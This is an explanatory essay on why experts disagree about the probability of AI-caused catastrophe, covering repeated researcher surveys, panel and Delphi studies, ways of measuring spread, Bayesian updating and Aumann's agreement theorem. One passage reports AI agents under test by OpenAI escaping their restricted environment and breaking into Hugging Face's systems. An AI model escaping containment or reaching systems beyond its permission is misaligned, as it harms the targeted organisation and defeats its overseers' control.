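# Why experts go on disagreeing about AI risk, and whether their views converge

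## What expert disagreement and convergence mean

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and comparably severe loss of humanity's prospects. Many state their view as a probability, known as p(doom). Recorded estimates range from roughly zero to above 99%. Whether that range is narrowing is a separate question from how much a narrower range would prove.

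Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree sharply about whether AI could wipe out humanity, despite near-identical credentials. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI. In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone, perhaps within a decade. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Three weeks later, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. LeCun regards any number as a wild guess, but he has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Axios'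 *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted.

To agree, these two would first have to be talking about the same event over the same period. Then one of them would have to change his starting belief or his reading of the evidence, or defer to the other's judgement.

### Who counts as an expert

Here, an expert on AI risk is someone whose training, research or tested forecasting record bears on at least part of the question. Several groups qualify, and each lacks something that another has. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but building a system is different from forecasting its effects on society. Safety researchers study how AI might escape human control, though many of them chose the subject because it already worried them. Policy specialists know how governments and companies respond to danger, which matters a good deal if the outcome depends on regulation. Economists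 can model growth and incentives, but they have no independent source for the probability of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls calibrating that probability "a daunting task" and builds scenarios to match guesses that AI researchers had already made public. Superforecasters, generalists chosen for their measured accuracy, earned their record on short-range questions, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts for 2100.

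Members of these groups also dispute one another's standing. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at AI companies who talk about existential threats "aren't really engineers". That may be fair to some of them, but it doesn't apply to Hinton. On the other side, Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. Learning about AI safety may make people more concerned, but the same correlation would appear if people who were already concerned chose to read the safety literature.

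A more radical view is that nobody qualifies as an expert on AI extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models to draw on. She also cites the team that ran a large survey of AI researchers, who wrote that subject-matter experts often forecast poorly. This is a serious objection to treating any single figure as a measurement, including a confident 0%, which has no more data behind it than 10%.

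### When people answer different questions

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because experts are answering different questions. "Doom" can mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and there is no standard method for estimating the probability of any of these. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%, although things could go "really, really badly" without humanity dying out.

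Reports of what Hinton's "10% to 20%" measures vary in the same way. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gives it as the chance of catastrophic harm. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) gives it as the chance of extinction in the coming decades, and Fortune as the chance of extinction after someone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Fortune's version is conditional, so if Hinton thought there was a 50% chance that anyone would ever build superintelligence, a conditional 20% would add only 10 percentage points to the overall risk.

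The dates attached to these estimates also get misreported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put extinction above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade" instead, and Shendruk quotes him correctly but later writes "by 2030". The six-year difference matters. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gives a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030, and someone could agree with him and still accept Hinton's 10% for the next decade as a whole. Sceptics' estimates also rise steeply over very long periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that they gave a 30% chance of a catastrophic outcome within 1,000 years.

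Survey estimates of AI risk depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. In 2023 a survey team asked AI researchers for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no end date, and the median answer was 5%. When the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience an adapted version of the question, the median fell in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference to the self-selected audience, an added phrase about "unimpeded" development, the use of answer bands instead of free numbers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. The two medians alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

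Some disagreements are about what matters, so no forecast could settle them. TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, quotes LeCun as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with present methods, said on TVW's programme *The Impact* that superintelligence built that way would go catastrophically wrong. They differ partly over facts, since LeCun doubts that an AI takeover is plausible. But ranking the two harms also requires a judgement about how much worse extinction is than a world in which a few companies control what everyone reads. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives the arithmetic that persuades many people to put extinction first, in which cutting the risk by 0.1%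 saves over eight million lives in expectation. Someone could accept the probability but still reject that way of counting.

Two people can also give the same p(doom), or probability of AI catastrophe, while disagreeing about how likely each step towards it is. Suppose that catastrophe requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Ana thinks AGI is 90% likely this century and would have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. Ben thinks AGI is 10% likely and would have a 90% chance of leading to catastrophe. Both report a p(doom) of 9%. If someone builds AGI, Ana's figure would rise to 10% and Ben's to 90%.

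### Doubt in one mind, dispute between several

Disagreement between people is also different from one person's uncertainty. Gowers writes that he agreed to advise an AI safety institute because he does not know how much he ought to worry, and he calls himself far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. Hinton told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", and elsewhere he has called his figure a gut feeling. He had never claimed that it was scientific when Huang objected that a number does not become scientific because a scientist gives it (quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'*, 2026). Hinton gives the number to signal a serious risk, and he told the *Guardian* that you do not get on a bus if someone says there is a 10% chance that it will crash.

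A useful way to gauge this inner doubt is to ask how far a person's estimate might move after, say, a month of study. A hundred experts might all answer 10% and still be very uncertain, each admitting that a good argument could move them to 1% or 50%. Two others might each be sure of their answers, even if one said 0% and the other said 99.99%, the figure that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given. Surveys that collect only one number from each person measure the disagreement between people but not the doubt each person has.

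### Convergence, consensus and accuracy

Experts' views converge when the spread of their estimates on the same question shrinks over time. The median can move without this happening. If five experts give estimates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and only the middle one changes his mind, from 10% to 15%, the median also rises from 10% to 15% while the other four estimates stay the same. News reports often describe this sort of shift as experts coming round to a view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces a median forecast for human-level machine intelligence that moved from 2061 to 2047 between two surveys, but those medians alone don't show whether the respondents' forecasts had become more alike. It helps to question the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its expert panel, since otherwise the spread can shrink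 merely because different people answered.

Convergence is a process, while consensus is a state in which nearly all qualified people give the same answer, or answers close enough to support the same decision. Whether answers are close enough depends on what is at stake. A reader replying to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, since either is far too high. By that standard, a field split between 2% and 17% already has a consensus on whether to act, though it may have none on what to do. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) describes experts who all regard the danger as grave but differ on whether they want limits on releasing dangerous models, a complete stop to training superhuman ones, or a more general caution.

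Accuracy is a separate property again. For a forecaster who answers hundreds of questions it has a plain meaning: events given 10% should happen about a tenth of the time. A single event that either happens or does not cannot show that 10% was correct, and in the case of extinction nobody would be left to keep score. What an expert can still be right or wrong about is the probability that the available evidence supports. Suppose that this figure, if someone could work it out perfectly, were 10%. Two experts could then stand in any of four positions (the numbers are invented):

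| Case | One expert | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the truth | 10% | 10% |
| Agreement on an error | 1% | 1% |
| Lasting disagreement, one side right | 10% | 60% |
| Lasting disagreement, neither right | 1% | 60% |

An outsider sees only the estimates, not the 10% in the background, so he can tell whether a group agrees but not whether what it agrees on is true.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates. This agreement doesn't show that the figure is accurate. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the 241 answers may amount to far fewer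 independent judgements, and models may repeat the 10% figure because it appeared many times in their training text.

### How to measure the spread

The interquartile range is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up a sorted list and the answer three quarters of the way up. In a December 2024 survey that Hanania cites, those answers were 1% and 25%, so the range was 24 percentage points. A few wild answers can't distort this measure, but it also doesn't show how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. A quarter of that survey's respondents gave more than 25%, some as much as 100%, and the range would be the same if they had all answered 26%.

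Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Squaring gives disproportionate weight to answers far from the mean. Suppose five experts give estimates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, and the most worried one then moves to 40%. The standard deviation falls from about 33 points to about 14, while the interquartile range stays at 15 points, from 5% to 20%. Someone using variance would therefore report strong convergence where someone using the interquartile range would report none.

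Both of these measures use percentage points, so a step from 1% to 10% counts as smaller than one from 40% to 50%. That seems wrong for rare events, since moving from 1% to 10% is a much bigger change of mind. Comparing odds avoids this problem. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The odds ratio between two people is the higher odds divided by the lower.

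The two scales can point in opposite directions. Suppose Ana starts at 1% and Ben at 10%, and some years later Ana is at 10% and Ben at 50%:

| | Ana | Ben | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1% (1 to 99) | 10% (1 to 9) | 9 | 11 |
| Later | 10% (1 to 9) | 50% (1 to 1) | 40 | 9 |

The gap between the two people has more than quadrupled in percentage points but narrowed slightly as a ratio of odds. Both descriptions are correct. Percentage points matter to a government weighing expected losses, because each point of extinction risk represents about 80 million expected deaths. The ratio of odds indicates how much evidence separates the two people, which follows from Bayes' rule for updating beliefs.

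### Updating on evidence

That rule is Bayes' rule, and in terms of odds it takes one line:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express the prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say Ben puts catastrophe at 10%, odds of 1 to 9, and then sees a warning sign that he thinks is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Multiplying his odds by three gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is 25%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 possible worlds, 10 are heading for catastrophe and 90 are safe. If the sign appears in 60% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 20% of the safe ones, it appears in 6 of the 10 and 18 of the 90. Of the 24 worlds with the sign, 6 are heading for catastrophe, which is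 25%.

Ana, who began at 1%, sees the same sign and interprets it the same way. Her odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 2.9%. She and Ben have moved in the same direction for the same reason, but the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 22. The ratio of their odds is still 11, because the rule multiplied both their odds by three. Evidence that two people interpret the same way never changes that ratio, but enough of it will still bring their probabilities close together. After evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000, Ana would be at 99.0% and Ben at 99.9%.

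No evidence can change a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Field describes LeCun's estimate as "effectively zero", but LeCun's own comparison with nuclear war implies that it is small but above zero, and even a person who starts at one in a million can still learn from events.

People may also assign different likelihood ratios to the same event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hinton called what such agents can already do "a stark warning". LeCun blamed the break-in on leaky, badly designed test environments and said the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do. On his reading, incidents like this would occur about as often whether or not AI was ever going to threaten humanity, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and his estimate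 should hardly move. If two people both put the risk at 10% before the break-in, and one read it as Ben read his warning sign while the other agreed with LeCun, the first would move to 25% and the second would stay at about 10%.

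## What repeated surveys show since 2016

The longest record of expert opinion on AI risk comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times since 2016. Between the first survey and the fourth, the date by which researchers collectively expect AI to outperform people at everything moved 19 years earlier, and their median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction rose from 5% to 10%. Individual researchers' estimates still differ widely, and the published figures give no good evidence that the spread has narrowed.

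### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts sends its survey to people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some questions are about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others are about how good or bad the long-run results will be. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) the third. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reported the fourth in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

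| Fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Year when machine intelligence reaches a 50% chance | Years away | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

The last column mixes two question wordings. The 2016 and 2022 figures are for a long-run outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the two later figures are for extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts asked about both in 2023 and got a median of 5% for each, so the change in wording probably makes little difference. AI Impacts notes that a 2019 survey by a different team, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a median of 2% on a similar question.

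Each year in the table is the year in which the average of respondents' forecasts reaches a 50% chance of machine intelligence, not the middle respondent's answer. Some respondents name the years by which the chance reaches certain levels, and others give the chance by certain years. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves. Averaging can hide large disagreements. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half were certain of 2100, the average curve would stay at 50% for the seventy years in between, and any year picked from that period would match nobody's view.

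AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of one. After pooling the questions about tasks and occupations, it gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Individual answers vary even more than this suggests, with the middle half of respondents putting the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, a nearly 150-fold difference in odds.

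Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of human-level AI barely moved, and the wait shortened mainly because six years had passed. The date then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes that the release changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. But AI Impacts also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022, so the shift reflects both a change of opinion and a change in who answered.

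The predicted date for AGI has moved earlier with each new survey. It would have moved later if forecasters always placed AGI the same number of years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a similar pattern, called moving-horizon bias, in which forecasters put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks, though the finding comes from a small dataset. The last two surveys, at 24 and 18 years, fall within that range, but the first two don't.

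### Has the spread narrowed?

The 2023 and 2024 surveys are the best ones to compare because researchers answered the same general question about extinction or disempowerment in both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the 2023 mean. The fullest press account of the 2024 results is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu.

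| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving 10% or more | a third to a half, depending on the question | 51%, over three wordings together |
| Highest answer | 100% | 100% |

The doubling of the median makes the change in respondents' answers look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead, the median over the three wordings would have been below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

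The estimates probably did not move closer together between 2023 and 2024. Hanania reports that the interquartile range in 2024 ran from 1% to 25%, so the odds at the top of it were 33 times those at the bottom. For the 2023 range to have been wider than these 24 points, its upper quartile would have had to be above 24%, even though the median was 5%. That is possible, since a few very high answers clearly pulled the 2023 mean up, but the answers would have had to be remarkably skewed.

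An apparent jump in the share of high estimates is no better evidence of divergence than the median is of agreement. VentureBeat reported that one in ten respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcomes at least a 25% chance, and Portfolio's figure for 2024 is 26%. But the 2023 share probably comes from the question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, not the one about extinction. On the extinction question, more than a tenth of respondents almost certainly gave 25% or more, because the mean was 16.2%. If the lower half had averaged 3%, the next 40% had averaged 15% and the top tenth had averaged a very high 70%, the mean would have been only 14.5%.

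The gap between the mean and the median shrank from about 11 points to about 8. This gap reflects how lopsided the answers are, not how far apart they are. The change would fit a moderate rise in the lower estimates while those of the most worried researchers stayed the same. If that pattern continued for several more surveys, it would count as convergence, but one change between surveys is too little to go on, and in 2024 a quarter of the respondents still gave estimates of 1% or below.

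Researchers also disagree about what to do. AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, and the share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. But 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. People who disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe can evidently agree that it should be studied, which is a smaller step than slowing the whole industry down.

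### What the wording does

Wording has its largest effect on the forecast dates. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its questions. Some estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimate when every occupation will be fully automatable. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, but in 2024 they were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Because the assignment is random, the 56-year gap can't come from asking different kinds of researchers. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, although definitions and phrasing may contribute.

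This gap is nearly three times the 19-year shift in the headline date since 2016, but it has narrowed from about 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This is a kind of convergence, but between two phrasings rather than two camps. Perhaps researchers have begun to think of automation as a single event, or perhaps the gap is shrinking simply because both dates are getting closer to the present.

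Answers also depend on whether a survey asks about extinction directly. Portfolio also describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could easily have named misinformation instead, because it is already happening. The two results don't conflict, but each on its own would give a very different picture of the profession.

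### Who replies, and who is missing

When Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, presented the third survey in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened it. The objection is reasonable, because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond. In the survey run in 2024, 90% did not respond. According to Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for that survey, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

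AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses the concern that people who responded may differ from those who didn't. The team kept the survey's topic out of the invitation, paid people to take part, sent many reminders and looked up details of people who hadn't replied to see whether they differed from those who had. The *FAQ* also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a response rate of around 10% for a mailing list of this size. Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it. Even if the other 5% had all been the least worried people, and another 5% who were equally unworried had skipped the second question on extinction, the median answer to that question would still have been 5%.

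That calculation deals well with people who gave up halfway, but not with those who never started, and similar demographics don't guarantee similar opinions. Hiding the topic is the better defence because people can't avoid a subject they don't know about, although by the fourth survey some researchers may have recognised the survey from the headlines. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more had been twice as likely to reply in 2024 as everyone else. They made up 51% of respondents, but would then be only 34% of all the researchers invited, which is considerably lower but still about a third.

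A bias that stayed constant across surveys would barely distort the trend. But the response rate has halved since 2016, so there is no strong reason to assume the bias has stayed constant.

The survey also reaches few people at the companies that build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts takes its names from conferences where these companies publish less and less, and the survey team thinks their researchers are probably underrepresented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth. If this difference holds more widely,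 a survey with few laboratory staff will underrepresent one side of the disagreement and understate its extent.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, has published interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50% and another, Neel Nanda, at 10% or more. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts, and it admits that people with something to say were more likely to accept and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews therefore show that some current or former laboratory staff give high estimates, but not how common those estimates are.

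The answers to the fourth survey also predate the events of 2025 and 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. A much smaller poll gives some idea of opinion since then. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 researchers online in early October 2026. AGI here meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The researchers disagreed even about whether it already existed. About 22% said it did, 24% expected it within two years, and 4% said nobody could ever build it. Just over half thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. Each figure could easily be off by several points in a sample this small, and Cybernews didn't ask for a probability of extinction.

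### Why it helps to ask the same people again

AI Impacts surveys a new list of authors each time, so a change in the results may only reflect a change in who responded. Suppose that half of a field puts the risk at 1% and half at 20%. If half of the sceptics retire and are replaced by newcomers who put it at 20%, the mean rises from 10.5% to about 15% and the spread narrows, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

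A panel avoids this problem by asking the same people each time. Its organisers can compare each person's answers to see who moved, in which direction, and whether the people at the extremes moved towards the middle. Some people may still drop out, but the organisers will have their earlier answers.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a rare early check on whether the same people change their forecasts. In late 2019, a group who had answered the 2016 survey were questioned again, and their collective forecast for machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that these researchers had grown more sceptical. Still, their forecast showed no sign of moving earlier over those three years, while the wider 2019 survey gave earlier dates for near-term milestones than before.

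### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow experts in this way. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, and also surveys the general public. Superforecasters answer too, for comparison.

Its first results showed large differences between the experts, two of which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises. The top quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30%. The top quarter also expected AI-discovered drugs to make up half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the bottom quarter expected a tenth. Experts therefore disagree strongly even on questions that don't mention catastrophe.

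LEAP can also separate this disagreement from each expert's own doubt when forecasters give a range of possible outcomes. Their individual distributions then go into one pooled distribution, whose variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance of people's central estimates

Suppose Ana expects AGI in 2040 and Ben in 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each forecast has a variance of 100. Their central estimates are each 10 years from the 2050 average, which adds another 100. The pooled forecast therefore has a variance of 200, half from each person's own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. If a year later both have narrowed their standard deviation to 5 years without moving their central estimates, the total falls to 125. A chart of the pooled forecast would look much narrower, but Ana and Ben would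 still be 20 years apart, and their disagreement would account for 80% of the remaining variance.

The AI Impacts surveys also show, though less precisely, that researchers disagree with one another and that many are unsure themselves. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that machine intelligence was more likely to have good results than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result.

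LEAP's eighth wave ran in April and May 2026. One question used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems: the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the groups gave the following median forecasts:

| | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year when models manage eight-hour tasks |
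|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The three groups nearly agreed about the next eight months but were up to nine years apart on what would follow. Everyone could start from the same published figure, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a forecast for December can stray only so far from it. Over a longer period, small differences in the assumed rate of growth compound. Agreement on near-term questions is therefore weak evidence of agreement on distant ones, and questions about catastrophe are among the most distant. The timing of the answers may have added to the differences, because METR published a result for Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, near the end of the survey period, and only people who answered late could have seen it.

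The same wave asked about AGI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates are later than the 2042 that AI Impacts found for machines that can do every task, including physical work, even though AGI as defined here is easier and should come first. The two surveys asked different experts and combined their answers differently, and the 2050 date assumes that panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Any of these could contribute to the eight-year gap, so it doesn't measure a difference of opinion about AI.

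### A disputed question

For LEAP, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario came closest to reality, and the average answer was 23%. Early accounts misreported this as the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and Wladawsky-Berger's summary repeats the error.

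The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ greatly from the probability she gives that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would answer 23% even though she gives the rapid scenario no chance. A colleague who sees a 23% chance of progress so obviously rapid that the whole panel will agree on it, and otherwise expects nobody to choose it, would also answer 23%. The average answer therefore can't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, and two experts who give the same answer may disagree about the future.

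A commentator who writes as titotal published an analysis of the error, and the institute corrected its report. The new wording, quoted in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, is that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a decent reason for asking indirectly, since a vague scenario has no official result but forecasts can be scored against the panel's later vote. The AGI question in the eighth wave also relies on a vote, but respondents give the chance that a majority will agree, which is an ordinary probability.

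### When experts see one another's answers

A Delphi study is designed to let experts influence one another, unlike the surveys described so far, which keep respondents apart. Experts answer anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the study.

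The experts rated 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, for the five years to 2030. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of them a chance above 10% of ending in catastrophe. They put five above 10% even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks, including dangerous AI capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power. These figures are not comparable with anyone's p(doom), because the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, as well as more than a million deaths. A bad financial crash could exceed that loss without threatening humanity.

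After this exchange, the experts still had different priorities. When they named their top three concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation, and 22.1% disinformation. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists, so experts chose even the most popular one only about twice as often as they would have at random.

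The headline results are the panel's pooled ratings, which don't show how much closer the experts came between the first round and the third. Even a clear narrowing would be hard to interpret. Suppose five experts begin at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and each moves halfway towards the group's median of 10%. Their new estimates are 5.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 25%, and the interquartile range has halved from 15 points to 7.5. They might have moved because someone pointed out a fact the rest had missed, or equally because it is uncomfortable to be the odd one out, or because each assumed the others knew something they didn't.

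IDM says that the method limits pressure to conform. Anonymity helps with one kind of pressure, since nobody has to contradict a famous professor to his face. But an expert who learns that most of the panel disagrees with him feels some pull towards the majority, even if he never finds out who they are. A study could measure that pull by giving some panellists only the group's numbers, giving others only the arguments, and asking a third group simply to answer again. If the panellists who saw only the numbers moved as far as those who read the arguments, most of the narrowing would be due to conformity.

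## When reasoning from shared evidence should produce agreement

Experts whose estimates move closer together in a Delphi study may be giving in to the majority, or they may be learning from one another. An expert's honest probability reflects what she knows, so it can give others good reason to change their own estimates even if she doesn't explain her evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people who start from the same assumptions and reason correctly cannot knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event. Experts on AI risk knowingly hold different probabilities, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail for them.

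### Aumann's theorem

The theorem applies to two people who meet three conditions. They must have a common prior, meaning that they would give every claim the same probability if they had the same information. They must both update by Bayes' rule. And their current probabilities must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Their probabilities are then equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence.

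Common knowledge is the least familiar of these conditions, and it is stronger than knowing what the other person thinks. Aumann shows this with four equally likely possibilities, which can be pictured as cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card and asks Ana and Ben for the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. In fact it is the 1. Ana learns only whether the card is in the low pair (1 and 2) or the high pair (3 and 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules.

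Ana sees that the card is a 1 or a 2, so her probability is 1/2. Ben knows that it is a 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure without asking. Ana knows that the card isn't the 4, so Ben must be at 1/3, and Ben knows that Ana would be at 1/2 with either pair. But Ben can't be sure that Ana knows his figure, because if the card were the 3, she would be wondering whether he had seen the 4. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and they can differ. Once Ana and Ben start announcing them in turn, the difference disappears:

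| Turn | Announcement | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this with either pair |
| 2 | Ben: 1/3 | The card isn't the 4, which Ana already knew |
| 3 | Ana: 1/2 | The card is a 1 or a 2, because with the high pair Ana would now know it was the 3 and say 0 |
| 4 | Ben: 1/2 | They agree |

Ben changes his mind because Ana did not change hers. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982, and restate in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that an exchange like this one always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and there are finitely many possibilities.

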